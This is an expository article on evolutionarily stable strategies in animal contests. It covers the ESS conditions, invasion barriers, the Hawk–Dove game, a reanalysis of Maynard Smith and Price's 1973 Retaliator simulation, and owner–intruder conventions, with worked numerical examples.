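# Evolutionarily stable strategies in contests, and games that have none

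## What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace by natural selection once nearly everyone in a population uses it. The concept is central to evolutionary game theory, which studies traits whose success depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Whether fighting hard benefits an animal, for example, depends on how hard others fight. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) to explain why animals of the same species so often settle conflicts without serious injury. Biologists have since applied it to parental care, signalling and cooperation, and economists use it to choose among equilibria when a game has several.

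### The population and its payoffs

In the standard setting, members of a very large population meet at random in pairs. Each pair plays a game, such as a contest over food in which either animal may threaten, attack or leave. Each animal's payoff depends on both choices, and the options and payoff rules are the same for both. Animals inherit their strategies rather than working out what to do, and they pass those strategies on to their offspring. A pure strategy is a single fixed action, while a mixed strategy selects among actions with set probabilities, such as attacking with probability 0.3. E(x, y) is the expected payoff of playing x against an opponent who plays y.

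Payoffs measure reproductive success. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) regarded this as the main justification for applying game theory to animals. Every outcome for an animal can be measured in one unit, its contribution to future offspring, whereas a theorist studying people has to place money, injury and death on a single scale of preference, and it is far from clear how. In the computer simulations of Maynard Smith and Price, a win added 60 units, a serious injury subtracted 100 and a scratch subtracted 2, while a short contest added up to 20 for the time and energy saved. These numbers are invented, but a field biologist could in principle measure the real values.

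If the game has finitely many actions, its payoffs can be written in a table A, where a_ij is the payoff to action i against action j. The payoff of one mixed strategy against another is an average over the table, E(x, y) = Σ x_i a_ij y_j, or x′Ay in matrix notation. E is therefore linear in each argument. For example, playing x half the time and z half the time earns the average of what x and z earn against the same opponent. Most of the results below follow from this linearity.

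### From sex ratios to antlers

The reasoning behind evolutionarily stable strategies predates the term and was first used to explain why most species produce about as many males as females. Hamilton (1967) set out the geneticist Ronald Fisher's explanation in steps. Suppose male births are rarer than female ones. A newborn male then has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons have more grandchildren than average, and the tendency spreads. The advantage disappears as the ratio approaches one to one. The same argument applies if female births are rarer. Hamilton noted the similarity to the "theory of games", with each parent in effect playing against the population. *The rarer-sex effect* (Gardner, 2023) traces the argument back to Darwin in 1871 and to Karl Düsing, a doctoral student at Jena who formulated it mathematically in 1883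 by counting grandchildren. Maynard Smith gave particular credit to Hamilton and to the ecologist Robert MacArthur, who in 1965 had looked for a sex ratio that was evolutionarily stable in exactly the later sense, without mentioning game theory.

Price, an American with wide interests and little formal background in biology, introduced animal fights to the subject. In August 1968 he sent *Nature* a long manuscript called "Antlers, Intraspecific Combat, and Altruism". Maynard Smith refereed it. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) describes his review as favourable but asking for cuts. Price put the manuscript aside, and Maynard Smith, who wanted to use the idea, had to track him down. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith recalled getting an address from *Nature* and, as far as he could remember, going to bang on the door. He published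 a few pages on the method in a 1972 book of essays, crediting Price as someone "better at having ideas than at publishing them", and their joint paper followed a year later. The historian Oren Harman later rediscovered the lost manuscript and told its story in *Birth of the first ESS* (2011).

Maynard Smith and Price's joint paper tried to explain why some animals hold back in fights. Many snakes wrestle their rivals without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The usual explanation at the time was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain restraint by its benefit to the individual, so they had to define precisely what it means for a behaviour to survive competition from its alternatives. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had tried to bring game theory into evolution in 1961,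 but his approach didn't help with this problem because its players were a whole species and the natural environment.

### Deriving the two conditions

Suppose almost everyone plays p, the resident strategy, and a small share ε of the population plays a mutant strategy q. A randomly met opponent is a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. The average payoffs are therefore

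resident: (1 − ε)E(p, p) + εE(p, q)

mutant: (1 − ε)E(q, p) + εE(q, q)

Subtracting the mutant's payoff from the resident's gives the resident's advantage, D(q, ε):

D(q, ε) = (1 − ε)[E(p, p) − E(q, p)] + ε[E(p, q) − E(q, q)]

The strategy p is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant q different from p, this advantage is positive whenever ε is small enough.

The bracket multiplied by 1 − ε compares the two strategies against residents, whom everyone meets nearly all the time. If it is positive, the resident does better as long as mutants are rare, however well mutants may do against each other. If it is negative, rare mutants outearn residents and spread. Only if it is exactly zero do the rare encounters with mutants matter, and then the sign of the other bracket settles the outcome. So p is an ESS exactly when it meets two conditions:

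- **First-order condition:** E(p, p) ≥ E(q, p) for every q.
- **Tie-breaking condition:** if q differs from p and E(p, p) = E(q, p), then E(p, q) > E(q, q).

Maynard Smith and Price defended the tie-breaking condition with a slightly different argument. A mutant that does as well as the resident against residents is under no selection while it is rare, so its numbers change by chance (genetic drift). Sooner or later meetings between two mutants become common, and the payoffs in those meetings then affect selection. The derivation from a mixed population came in Maynard Smith's 1974 paper and is more useful because it also shows how rare the mutant has to be.

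The Stag Hunt, a standard example that Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, also uses, makes this concrete. Each of two hunters goes after hare or stag. A hare hunter always catches something; a stag hunter succeeds only if the partner hunts stag too. With a hare worth 2 and a share of a stag worth 5, the payoffs to the row strategy are:

| | against Hare | against Stag |
|---|---|---|
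| Hare | 2 | 2 |
| Stag | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a share ε of mutant stag hunters appears in a population of resident hare hunters. A stag hunter earns 0 against a hare hunter and 5 against another stag hunter, while a hare hunter earns 2 against either. The residents' average advantage is 2(1 − ε) − 3ε = 2 − 5ε, which is positive when ε is below 0.4. This threshold is the invasion barrier, the share below which a mutant dies out. Above it, the stag hunters meet each other often enough to take over. In general, if a mutant earns F less than a resident against residents and G more against mutants, the barrier is F/(F + G). If G is 0, the barrier is 1, and the mutant dies out at any share below that.

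Stag is also an ESS of this game, with a barrier of 0.6 against hare hunters. A population of hare hunters is stable even though they would all eat better if they all switched to stag, because evolutionary stability depends on whether a rare deviant prospers.

### Strict equilibria, equilibria and the ESS between them

Game theorists already knew the first-order condition. A best reply to an opponent's strategy is one that does at least as well against that opponent as any other strategy. A strategy that is a best reply to itself is a symmetric Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short. If it is the only best reply to itself, the equilibrium is strict. Every strict equilibrium is an ESS, and every ESS is an equilibrium.

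Every strict equilibrium is an ESS. If p is the only best reply to itself, then E(p, p) > E(q, p) for every other q, so the first-order condition holds without ties. Every ESS is also an equilibrium, because the first-order condition defines an equilibrium. If some q did better than p against residents playing p, q would begin to spread as soon as a few mutants played it.

The converse of each statement is false. The Stag Hunt's third equilibrium, in which each player hunts hare with probability 3/5 and stag with probability 2/5, is not an ESS. Against this mixture a hare hunter earns 2, and a stag hunter earns 5 × 2/5, which is also 2. Every strategy therefore earns 2 against the mixture, so the mixture is a best reply to itself. It fails the tie-breaking condition against pure stag hunters, who earn 5 against each other while the mixture earns 3.2 against them. It also fails against pure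 hare hunters, who earn 2 against each other while the mixture earns 1.2 against them.

For the other gap, take a game with two actions and these payoffs:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

Against A, a mutant that plays B earns the same as a resident, so A is not a strict equilibrium. Against B, however, A earns 1 and B earns 0. A mutant that plays B with probability t also ties with the resident against A, but against that mutant the resident earns t² more than the mutant does. A is therefore an ESS. Its advantage comes only from encounters with mutants, so selection against B is weak while B is rare. At share ε, B's disadvantage is only ε.

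Ties like this occur in every mixed equilibrium, which is why a strict equilibrium must be pure. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average can equal the highest payoff available only if every action in it earns that payoff. So if p is a best reply to itself and uses both "attack" and "threaten", then always attacking is also a best reply to p, and so is always threatening. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, state this result in passing as something that necessarily holds. It matters for the theory of contests because a mixed ESS always depends on the tie-breaking condition.

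The same fact limits how many ESSs a game can have. Let p be an ESS and let q be another strategy that uses only actions p also uses. Then q does as well against p as p does, so the tie-breaking condition gives E(p, q) > E(q, q). Since q is not a best reply to itself, it is not an equilibrium and cannot be an ESS. This is the Bishop–Cannings theorem, which Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, describe as extremely useful for working out which sets of ESSs a game can have. It implies that an ESS that uses every action is the only ESS in its game.

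### Mutants close to the resident

So far the mutants have been very different from the resident, such as "always hunt stag" in a population that never does. Natural variation is often smaller. In a game with finitely many actions, a strategy that resists the very different mutants also resists those almost identical to it.

A nearby mutant there is one that behaves like the resident most of the time and does something else, r, only a fraction δ of the time. Write it as q = (1 − δ)p + δr. By linearity its shortfall against residents is

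E(p, p) − E(q, p) = δ[E(p, p) − E(r, p)]

which is δ times the shortfall of r itself. A hare hunter who tries for stag one time in ten loses 0.2 per encounter with residents where a full-time stag hunter loses 2. Making δ smaller shrinks the disadvantage in proportion and never changes its sign. If p passes the first-order test against every r, it has already passed it against every mixture of p with r, and close mutants add no new first-order test.

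The whole advantage, including encounters between mutants, scales in a similar way. A population with a share ε of these mutants plays r a fraction εδ of the time overall, so

D(q, ε) = δ D(r, εδ)

A mutant that deviates one time in ten therefore has to be ten times as common as one that always deviates before its deviations meet each other as often. The barrier against it is ten times as high, up to the maximum of 1. Among hare hunters, the barrier is 0.4 against mutants that always hunt stag and 0.8 against those that do so half the time. Mutants that hunt stag one time in ten cannot gain at any share. A resident that fails the test can be invaded even by mutants close to it. Against the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, a mutant that leans slightly towards stag has an advantage of 1.8εδ², so it invades, though slowly when δ is small.

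The scaling rule implies that the barriers have a common floor, so each ESS of a finite game has a single share below which every mutant dies out. The lowest barriers belong to the mutants farthest from p, those that drop some action p uses altogether. These mutants form a closed set that does not contain p, and the barrier is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a positive minimum. Closer mutants have higher barriers. Without the floor, a population of any given size might always have some mutant for which a single individual exceeded the barrier. The floor applies to only one kind of mutant at a time. If two kinds arrive together, the resident still earns more than their average, but one of them may do better than the resident while the other does worse.

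Setting ε = 1 in the scaling rule gives the other result. The left side becomes E(p, q) − E(q, q), the comparison of the two strategies against the mutant alone, and the right side becomes δD(r, δ). If p is an ESS, the right side is positive for all small δ, so p does better against every sufficiently close q than q does against itself. The argument also works backwards: if p beats every nearby q in this way, then D(r, δ) is positive for every r at small δ, which is the definition of an ESS. Hence

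p is an ESS if and only if E(p, q) > E(q, q) for every q near p, other than p itself.

Hofbauer and Sigmund give this equivalence and add that if p uses every action, the inequality holds for all q, not only those near p. The requirement that it hold near p is usually called local superiority. Cressman and Apaloo consider this requirement the better starting point for extending the ESS beyond payoff tables, since it combines both conditions in one comparison.

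None of this automatically applies to traits that vary by degrees, such as how long an animal waits or how large it grows. A slightly larger size is not a mixture of the old size and a much larger one, and payoff need not be linear in size. Such traits need a separate condition. If the resident value lies inside the possible range, the derivative of a mutant's payoff with respect to its own trait value must be zero at the resident value. *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) describes this as a lack of directional selection.

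### The quadratic test

Checking the tie-breaking condition against every alternative best reply sounds laborious. The mathematician John Haigh, in an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, reduced it to a property of the payoff table. Apply the payoff form to the difference p − q on both sides and multiply out:

(p − q)′A(p − q) = [E(p, p) − E(q, p)] − [E(p, q) − E(q, q)]

These are the two brackets of the resident's advantage, one minus the other. When p and q tie against the resident, the first is zero and what remains is minus the tie-breaking margin. The tie-breaking condition is therefore the same as

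(p − q)′A(p − q) < 0 for every q ≠ p that ties with p against p.

Both strategies are lists of probabilities, so the entries of p − q add up to zero. With two actions, the difference therefore has the form (t, −t), and the test depends only on the sign of a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁. An equilibrium that relies on the tie-breaking condition is evolutionarily stable if the two payoffs for meeting the same action add up to less than the two for meeting the other action. In the Stag Hunt these sums are 7 and 2, so the mixed equilibrium is not stable. In the table with A and B they are 2 and 3, so A is stable.

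Haigh also proved that a game with two actions always has an ESS unless its payoffs are trivial, and this follows easily from the test. If either action earns strictly more against itself than the other action earns against it, that action is a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. Otherwise, each action does at least as well against the other as the other does against itself. If exactly one of these two comparisons is a tie, the game is like the one with A and B, and the ESS is the action against which both actions earn the same. If neither is a tie, there is a mixed equilibrium, and adding the two inequalities shows that it passes the test. If both are ties, an animal's own choice never affects its payoff, which is the trivial case.

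For a mixed equilibrium p that uses every action, every strategy q does as well against p as p does, so the test has to hold for all differences whose entries sum to zero. The test then depends only on the payoff table, not on p. Haigh used this to look for tables on which the quadratic form is always positive and no pure strategy is a best reply to itself, and with three actions he found one with no ESS.

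### Change over time, and strategies that only hold their own

The definition compares payoffs at one moment. To follow a population through time, theorists most often use the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978. It sets the growth rate of each strategy's share x_i equal to its payoff minus the population average:

dx_i/dt = x_i[(Ax)_i − x′Ax]

With only a resident and a mutant present, the replicator equation becomes dε/dt = −ε(1 − ε)D(q, ε), so a mutant whose share is below its invasion barrier shrinks towards zero, and p is an ESS exactly when this happens to every mutant introduced on its own. The equation also covers populations in which each animal plays one pure action and the mixture exists only in the proportions playing each action. Maynard Smith offered this as one of two ways a species might realise a mixed ESS; in the other, every individual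 randomises. Cressman and Apaloo report that a population close to an ESS returns to it under the replicator equation, but that with three or more actions some strategies that are not ESSs also attract the population. The guarantee of return depends on continuous change and can fail when generations are discrete.

A strategy that fails the ESS conditions only because of a tie is called neutrally stable. It meets the first-order condition and, if a mutant ties with it there, does at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself. No mutant can beat it, but at least one can match it on both counts. The best-known strategy of the 1973 paper, "Retaliator", is an example. It fights by harmless convention unless attacked, and then strikes back. "Mouse" also fights by convention but flees if attacked. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation results, both earn 29.0 against Retaliator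 and 29.0 against Mouse, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS while noting that Mouse does equally well, but by their own two-part definition Retaliator is only neutrally stable. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, mention that critics soon questioned the claim on numerical grounds as well. In the model, Mouse can increase by drift in a population of Retaliators because the two earn the same payoffs. Once Mouse passes about 7 per cent, "Prober-Retaliator", which tries an occasional attack and presses on if the opponent does not hit back, earns more than Retaliator and replaces it as the most common type.

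## The Hawk–Dove game: an ESS that is not a strict equilibrium

The Hawk–Dove game is the standard model of two animals contesting a prize that only one can have. Grodwohl and Parker describe it as a one-move simplification of the 1973 simulation, and Leimar and McNamara note that people often wrongly cite it as the model in the 1973 paper. Each animal plays Hawk or Dove. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is seriously injured. A Dove displays harmlessly and leaves if its opponent attacks.

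Winning adds V to an animal's reproductive success, and an injury subtracts C. Two Hawks have equal fighting ability, so each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. A Dove that meets a Hawk leaves unhurt with nothing. Two Doves settle the contest at no cost, and each wins half the time. The payoffs to the row action, with their values for V = 2 and C = 4, are:

| | against Hawk | against Dove |
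|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

These amounts come on top of the offspring an animal would have anyway, so a Dove that earns 0 can still breed.

With these values neither pure action is stable. A rare Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a rare Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1. If opponents play Hawk with probability p, Hawk earns 2 − 3p and Dove earns 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/2, and in general when p = V/C, so animals fight more when the prize is more valuable and less when injuries are worse. Animals that play Hawk half the time earn 1/2 per contest on average, less than the 1 they would earn if they all played Dove, because some of their contests end in injury.

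Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) concluded in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that the ESS is likely to be mixed in symmetric contests, where neither animal has a distinct role such as owner or intruder.

### Every mutant ties, and the resident wins the tie-break

Against a population that plays Hawk half the time, Hawk and Dove both earn 1/2, and so does every mixture of them. Any mutant therefore earns as much against residents as residents earn against each other. The equilibrium is not strict, and its stability depends entirely on encounters with mutants.

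Let p = V/C be the resident's probability of playing Hawk and q the mutant's. Against the mutant, Hawk earns (C/2)(p − q) more than Dove. The resident plays Hawk more often than the mutant does, by p − q, so its margin in the tie-breaking condition is

E(p, q) − E(q, q) = (p − q) × (C/2)(p − q) = (C/2)(p − q)²

This is positive for every q other than p, so p is an ESS. If the mutant is more aggressive than the resident, Dove is the better reply to it, and the resident plays Dove more often than the mutant does. If the mutant is less aggressive, Hawk is the better reply, and the resident plays Hawk more often. With V = 2 and C = 4, the resident earns −1/2 against a pure Hawk, while a Hawk earns −1 against another Hawk. The resident earns 3/2 against a pure Dove, while a Dove earns 1 against another Dove, so the resident does better by 1/2 in both cases.

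### Selection against near-identical mutants

Because the first-order comparison is always a tie, the resident's whole advantage over a mutant with share ε is

D(q, ε) = ε(C/2)(p − q)²

The mutant is at a disadvantage whatever its share of the population, so the invasion barrier is 1. But the disadvantage gets smaller as the mutant becomes rarer, and it is proportional to the square of the mutant's distance from the resident. The last column below uses the replicator equation, with payoffs treated as growth rates per generation.

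| Mutant's probability of Hawk | Disadvantage at a 10% share | Disadvantage at a 1% share | Generations to fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | about 200 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | about 5,000 |
| 0.51 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 | about 500,000 |

Each further halving takes about twice as long as the one before, because the mutant's disadvantage halves along with its share. Against a strict equilibrium, a rare mutant's disadvantage hardly depends on its share, so each halving takes about the same time. In a real, finite population, chance would affect a mutant like the one in the last row far more than selection would.

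The distance between p and q enters twice. The mutants shift the population's overall frequency of Hawk by ε(q − p), which makes the action they favor slightly less profitable than the other. They also play that less profitable action more often than residents do, by the same distance between p and q.

Selection acts much more strongly on the overall frequency of Hawk than on how individuals produce it. If 60 per cent of all actions are Hawk, Hawk earns 0.2 and Dove earns 0.4, so a population of pure Hawks and pure Doves quickly moves back towards one half Hawk. But if equal numbers of pure Hawks and pure Doves join residents who randomise, the overall frequency stays at one half, all three types earn 1/2, and selection favours none of them.

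### When the prize is worth at least as much as the injury

If V is greater than C, even a fight between two Hawks pays on average. With V = 6 and C = 4, a Hawk earns 1 against another Hawk and a Dove earns 0, so Hawk is the only best reply to itself. It is a strict equilibrium, although a population of Doves would earn 3 each. A mutant that plays Dove a fraction d of the time has a disadvantage of

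d(V − C)/2 + ε(C/2)d²

The first term comes from encounters with residents. It falls in proportion to d and does not depend on how rare the mutant is. A mutant that plays Dove one time in ten loses slightly more than 0.1 per contest, whatever its share of the population. This is about 500 times the disadvantage shown in the table for a mutant that plays Hawk with probability 0.6 and has a share of 1 per cent.

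If V equals C, the first term is zero. Every strategy then earns 0 against a Hawk, so Hawk is no longer a strict equilibrium. Hawk is still an ESS because the second term is positive. With V = C = 4, for example, a Hawk earns 4 against a mutant Dove, while another Dove earns only 2. A pure ESS can therefore have the same weak protection against mutants as a mixed one.

### Why two actions always leave an ESS

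Haigh's proof of the two-action theorem, in the appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, gives the ESS explicitly. Haigh first subtracts the same amount from all four payoffs so that action 1 earns 0 against itself, which leaves every comparison between strategies unchanged.

| | against action 1 | against action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | b |
| Action 2 | a | c |

If neither action is a strict equilibrium, a is at least 0 and b is at least c, and Haigh's candidate plays action 1 with probability

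p = (b − c)/(a + b − c)

Haigh left the check to the reader. It is the same calculation as for Hawk–Dove, with a + b − c in place of C/2. The resident's margin against a mutant is (a + b − c)(p − q)², which is positive except in the trivial case where a = 0 and b = c. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, the adjusted payoffs are a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2, which again give p = 1/2.

For two actions, Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, list four patterns of change under the replicator equation: the first action always takes over, the second always takes over, the outcome depends on which action starts above a threshold, or the population settles at a mixture. With three actions there are 49 types.

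### The 1973 simulation

The model of Maynard Smith and Price had five strategies. Two animals took turns, and on each turn an animal could fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then had to retreat. The strategies were:

- **Mouse** fights conventionally and retreats as soon as the opponent uses a dangerous tactic.
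- **Hawk** always fights dangerously.
- **Bully** attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, but switches to conventional tactics if the opponent fights dangerously and retreats if it does so again.
- **Retaliator** fights conventionally and answers each dangerous move with another.
- **Prober-Retaliator** behaves like Retaliator but makes an unprovoked attack 5 per cent of the time. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not respond in kind.

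The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings. On the scale where a win is worth 60, the average payoffs to the row strategy were:

| | Hawk | Bully | Mouse | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Bully | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Mouse | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Retaliator | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
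| Prober-Retaliator | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Each column gives the payoffs in a population made up almost entirely of one strategy. Among Hawks, Mouse and Bully both do better than Hawk, so Hawk is not an ESS. Mouse and Bully are not ESSs either, because other strategies do better in their columns. Among Retaliators, no strategy earns more than Retaliator's own 29.0, and Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator is an ESS. They called Prober-Retaliator "almost an ESS" because only Retaliator does better in its column, by 23.1 to 21.9. They expected a population to consist mainly of these two types and took the result as clear evidence that individual selection favours limited fighting over Hawk.

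### What was wrong with the Retaliator result

The published average payoffs give an ESS that Maynard Smith and Price did not report. It plays Hawk about 58 per cent of the time and Bully about 42 per cent. Both actions earn 20.4 against this mixture, while Mouse earns 19.5, Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and Retaliator 11.4. The mixture also passes the quadratic test. With these payoffs, a population that begins with enough Hawks and Bullies stays violent even if a few Retaliators appear.

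This ESS is fragile, however. The averages 20.4 and 19.5 are close, given that payoffs in single contests ranged from about 80 to below −100. *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) replaced the simulated averages with simple formulas for the prize, the injury and the time wasted. Under these formulas, Retaliator does exactly as well as Hawk against Hawks and Bullies, and better than Hawk does against Retaliators, so it can invade the mixture.

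Retaliator is only neutrally stable because it ties with Mouse. The tie does not depend on the exact payoffs, since a Mouse among Retaliators is never attacked and so never flees. Hamblin and Hurd (2007), in *Genetic algorithms and non-ESS solutions to game theory models*, point out that the formal definition of an ESS fails in this way whenever mutants differ from the resident strategy only in moves they never get to make.

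Other strategies can break the tie if mutation keeps introducing them. Occasional Hawks help Mice to spread, because a Mouse leaves before it gets hurt and so earns 41.8 more against a Hawk than a Retaliator does. Occasional Bullies and Prober-Retaliators favour Retaliators, which earn 37.6 more than Mice against a Bully, because the Bully backs down, and 5.9 more against a Prober-Retaliator. If all three are equally common, these effects almost cancel. Maynard Smith and Price added that young, old, sick or injured animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes, so a real population would always contain some.

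Unprovoked attacks become advantageous as Mice become more common. With the 1973 payoffs, Prober-Retaliator can invade a mixture of Retaliators and Mice once Mice exceed 7 per cent, Bully once they exceed 25 per cent, and Hawk once they exceed 48 per cent. Schuster and colleagues found the same weakness in their version. Every mixture of Mice and Retaliators is at rest under the replicator equation, so nothing returns the population to pure Retaliator when Mice increase by chance. Once enough Mice have accumulated, an aggressive type can invade, and the population may then return to Retaliator and begin the cycle again. This applies when the prize is worth more than the time that a conventional contest wastes. If it is worth less, two Retaliators harm each other more than they benefit by displaying for so long, and the population settles at a stable mixture of Bully and Retaliator.

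Adding Retaliator to the Hawk–Dove game gives a similar result. Retaliators share the prize with Doves and with each other but fight Hawks. *Shifts in evolutionary balance of phenotypes under environmental changes* reports that the ESS is still a mixture of Hawks and Doves. With V = 2 and C = 4, a Retaliator earns 0 against the half-and-half mixture, while a Hawk or a Dove earns 1/2. In a population of Retaliators, each earns 1, but Doves can increase by drift, and Hawks can invade once Doves make up more than two thirds of the population. The paper notes that mistakes in behaviour might change the outcome. For instance, an accidental attack would expose the difference between a Retaliator and a Dove.

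### When animals do fight dangerously

Maynard Smith and Price did not expect limited fighting in every species. They wrote that Hawk would become an ESS if a single dangerous move had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, because the animal that struck first would then usually win. Hawk would also do best if retreating unhurt were as harmful as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that has only one contest in its life.

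Field evidence strongly supports the second of these ideas. An injured animal loses offspring it would otherwise have had later, so an animal with few later chances to breed has little to lose. In Hawk–Dove terms, C is small relative to V. Leimar and McNamara report that newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death even though they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps emerging in the same fig also fight dangerously. A comparison of fig wasp species found more severe injuries where fewer females emerge in each fig, which is especially useful evidence because it links the damage to the scarcity of mates. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over the webs of females, which are hard to find. Researchers have fitted a model of these fights to data, including whether a fight ends in a lethal injury or in one male giving up.

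Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, give similar evidence. Females of some species fight over these hosts, and theory predicts that they will fight to the death when the current host is worth more than the hosts they can expect to find later. Hardy and Mesterton-Gibbons (2023), in *The evolutionarily stable strategy, animal contests, parasitoids, pest control and sociality*, find that the wasps' behaviour largely fits contest theory. Some species bite or sting, occasionally fatally, while others only push, kick and chase. Females carrying more mature eggs tend to win, probably because they can make better use of a host and so value it more.

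Leimar and McNamara conclude that life history, rather than the threat of retaliation, mainly determines whether animals fight dangerously. This substantially corrects the 1973 explanation, in which Retaliator had the central role. The evidence supports the view that V and C matter, but it does not show that animals play Hawk with probability V/C. An observer who sees an attack cannot tell whether the animal always attacks, attacks at random or responds to something the observer has not measured. Hardy and Mesterton-Gibbons argue that researchers can still test a model by comparing predicted and observed frequencies.

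### When fighting ability evolves too

The Hawk–Dove game treats the cost of injury as fixed, although the weapons and strength that determine it also evolve. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) let each animal inherit a fighting ability m between 0 and 1 as well as a probability of playing Hawk. In a fight between two Hawks, both animals' abilities determine who is likely to win and how much the loser suffers. Ability has no effect in contests that involve a Dove, so only the Hawk–Hawk entry of the payoff table can change as ability evolves.

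Király and colleagues hypothesised that evolution would minimise the cost of escalated fights, just as it limits their frequency, but found that it need not. As long as behaviour adapts much faster than ability, the probability of playing Hawk multiplied by the cost of losing a fight always equals V, so animals start fights less often if fights become more dangerous. This result, which they describe as a surprising conservation law, is the familiar formula p = V/C rearranged.

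The average loss from injuries falls as injuries get worse. Two Hawks meet with probability p², and each has a half chance of losing C, so the average loss per animal is p²C/2 = V²/(2C). With V = 2, raising C from 4 to 8 halves the frequency of Hawk, reduces this loss from 0.5 to 0.25, and raises each animal's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. This higher average does not make natural selection favour dangerous weapons, because a mutant with a different fighting ability spreads only if its own payoff is higher.

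In the example that Király and colleagues work through, V = 1 and an animal's chance of winning is its share of the two fighters' combined ability. Above a certain point, extra ability also makes defeat more costly, as might happen when courage turns into recklessness. These effects balance at m = 5/8, where animals play Hawk a quarter of the time. Any two equally able animals risk an injury cost of 4, so fights become neither more nor less dangerous as ability evolves. In other examples of theirs, the cost of injury is at a local maximum or minimum at the stable point.

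Selection against small changes in fighting ability differs from selection against small changes in the probability of playing Hawk. At m = 5/8, a mutant whose ability differs by 0.1 but whose behaviour is the same loses about 0.005 per contest with residents. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in ability, because the slope of the payoff is zero at the residents' ability. It does not shrink as the mutant becomes rarer, because it arises in contests with residents, and a lone mutant has no other opponents.

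## Owner against intruder: when only strict equilibria are stable

In the Hawk–Dove game so far, nothing distinguishes the two animals, so neither can base its behaviour on its role. In most real contests the animals differ, for example in size or in which arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker divided such differences into those that affect how much an animal gains by winning, those that affect its chance of winning a fight, and "uncorrelated" ones that affect neither. They doubted that a perfectly uncorrelated difference exists in nature, but analysed the case anyway. If such a difference can settle a contest, biologists can explain why an intruder leaves without finding a large advantage for the owner.

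### Ownership as a convention

Suppose each animal is the owner of the contested site in half its contests and the intruder in the other half, and always knows which. A strategy now needs an action for each role. Owners and intruders fight equally well and value the site equally, so the Hawk–Dove payoffs with V = 2 and C = 4 still apply. Theorists call "Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder" the Bourgeois strategy. Where everyone else plays it, the four pure strategies earn:

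| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Bourgeois is the only best reply to itself, so it is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. An animal that always plays Hawk risks injury against owners, and one that always plays Dove shares sites it could have kept. These mistakes reduce the animal's expected payoff by (C − V)/4 and V/4 per contest, respectively, so Bourgeois is stable whenever V is less than C.

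Nobody fights in this population, and the average payoff of 1 is twice what animals earn if they play Hawk half the time regardless of role. That mixture was the ESS when animals could not see their roles, and it leads to a serious fight in a quarter of all contests. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, introduces roles because real animals seem to fight less often than that. The mixture is no longer an ESS once animals can see their roles. Bourgeois mutants and residents both earn 0.5 against a resident, but against a Bourgeois mutant, another mutant earns 1 and a resident earns 0.5. When mutants make up a share ε of the population, their average payoff is therefore 0.5ε higher than the residents', so the convention can invade, though it spreads slowly while it is rare.

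Mutants that depart only slightly from the convention face much steadier selection. An intruder that attacks one time in ten loses 0.05 per contest on average, however rare it is. Geritz's calculation also implies that, with these payoffs, the convention survives as long as finding out who was there first reduces a contestant's payoff by less than 0.5 per contest.

Ownership works here like a coin toss that both animals can see. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles do not affect payoffs, the ESSs correspond to the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on linked signals from outside the game.

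### Why intruders do not usually win

The convention could equally favour the intruder, because exchanging the words "owner" and "intruder" in the table leaves every number the same. The strategy "Dove as owner, Hawk as intruder" earns 1 against itself, while always Hawk and always Dove each earn 0.5 against it and Bourgeois earns 0, so it is also an ESS. If both conventions are present in one population, the more common one earns more, so each has an invasion barrier of one half against the other.

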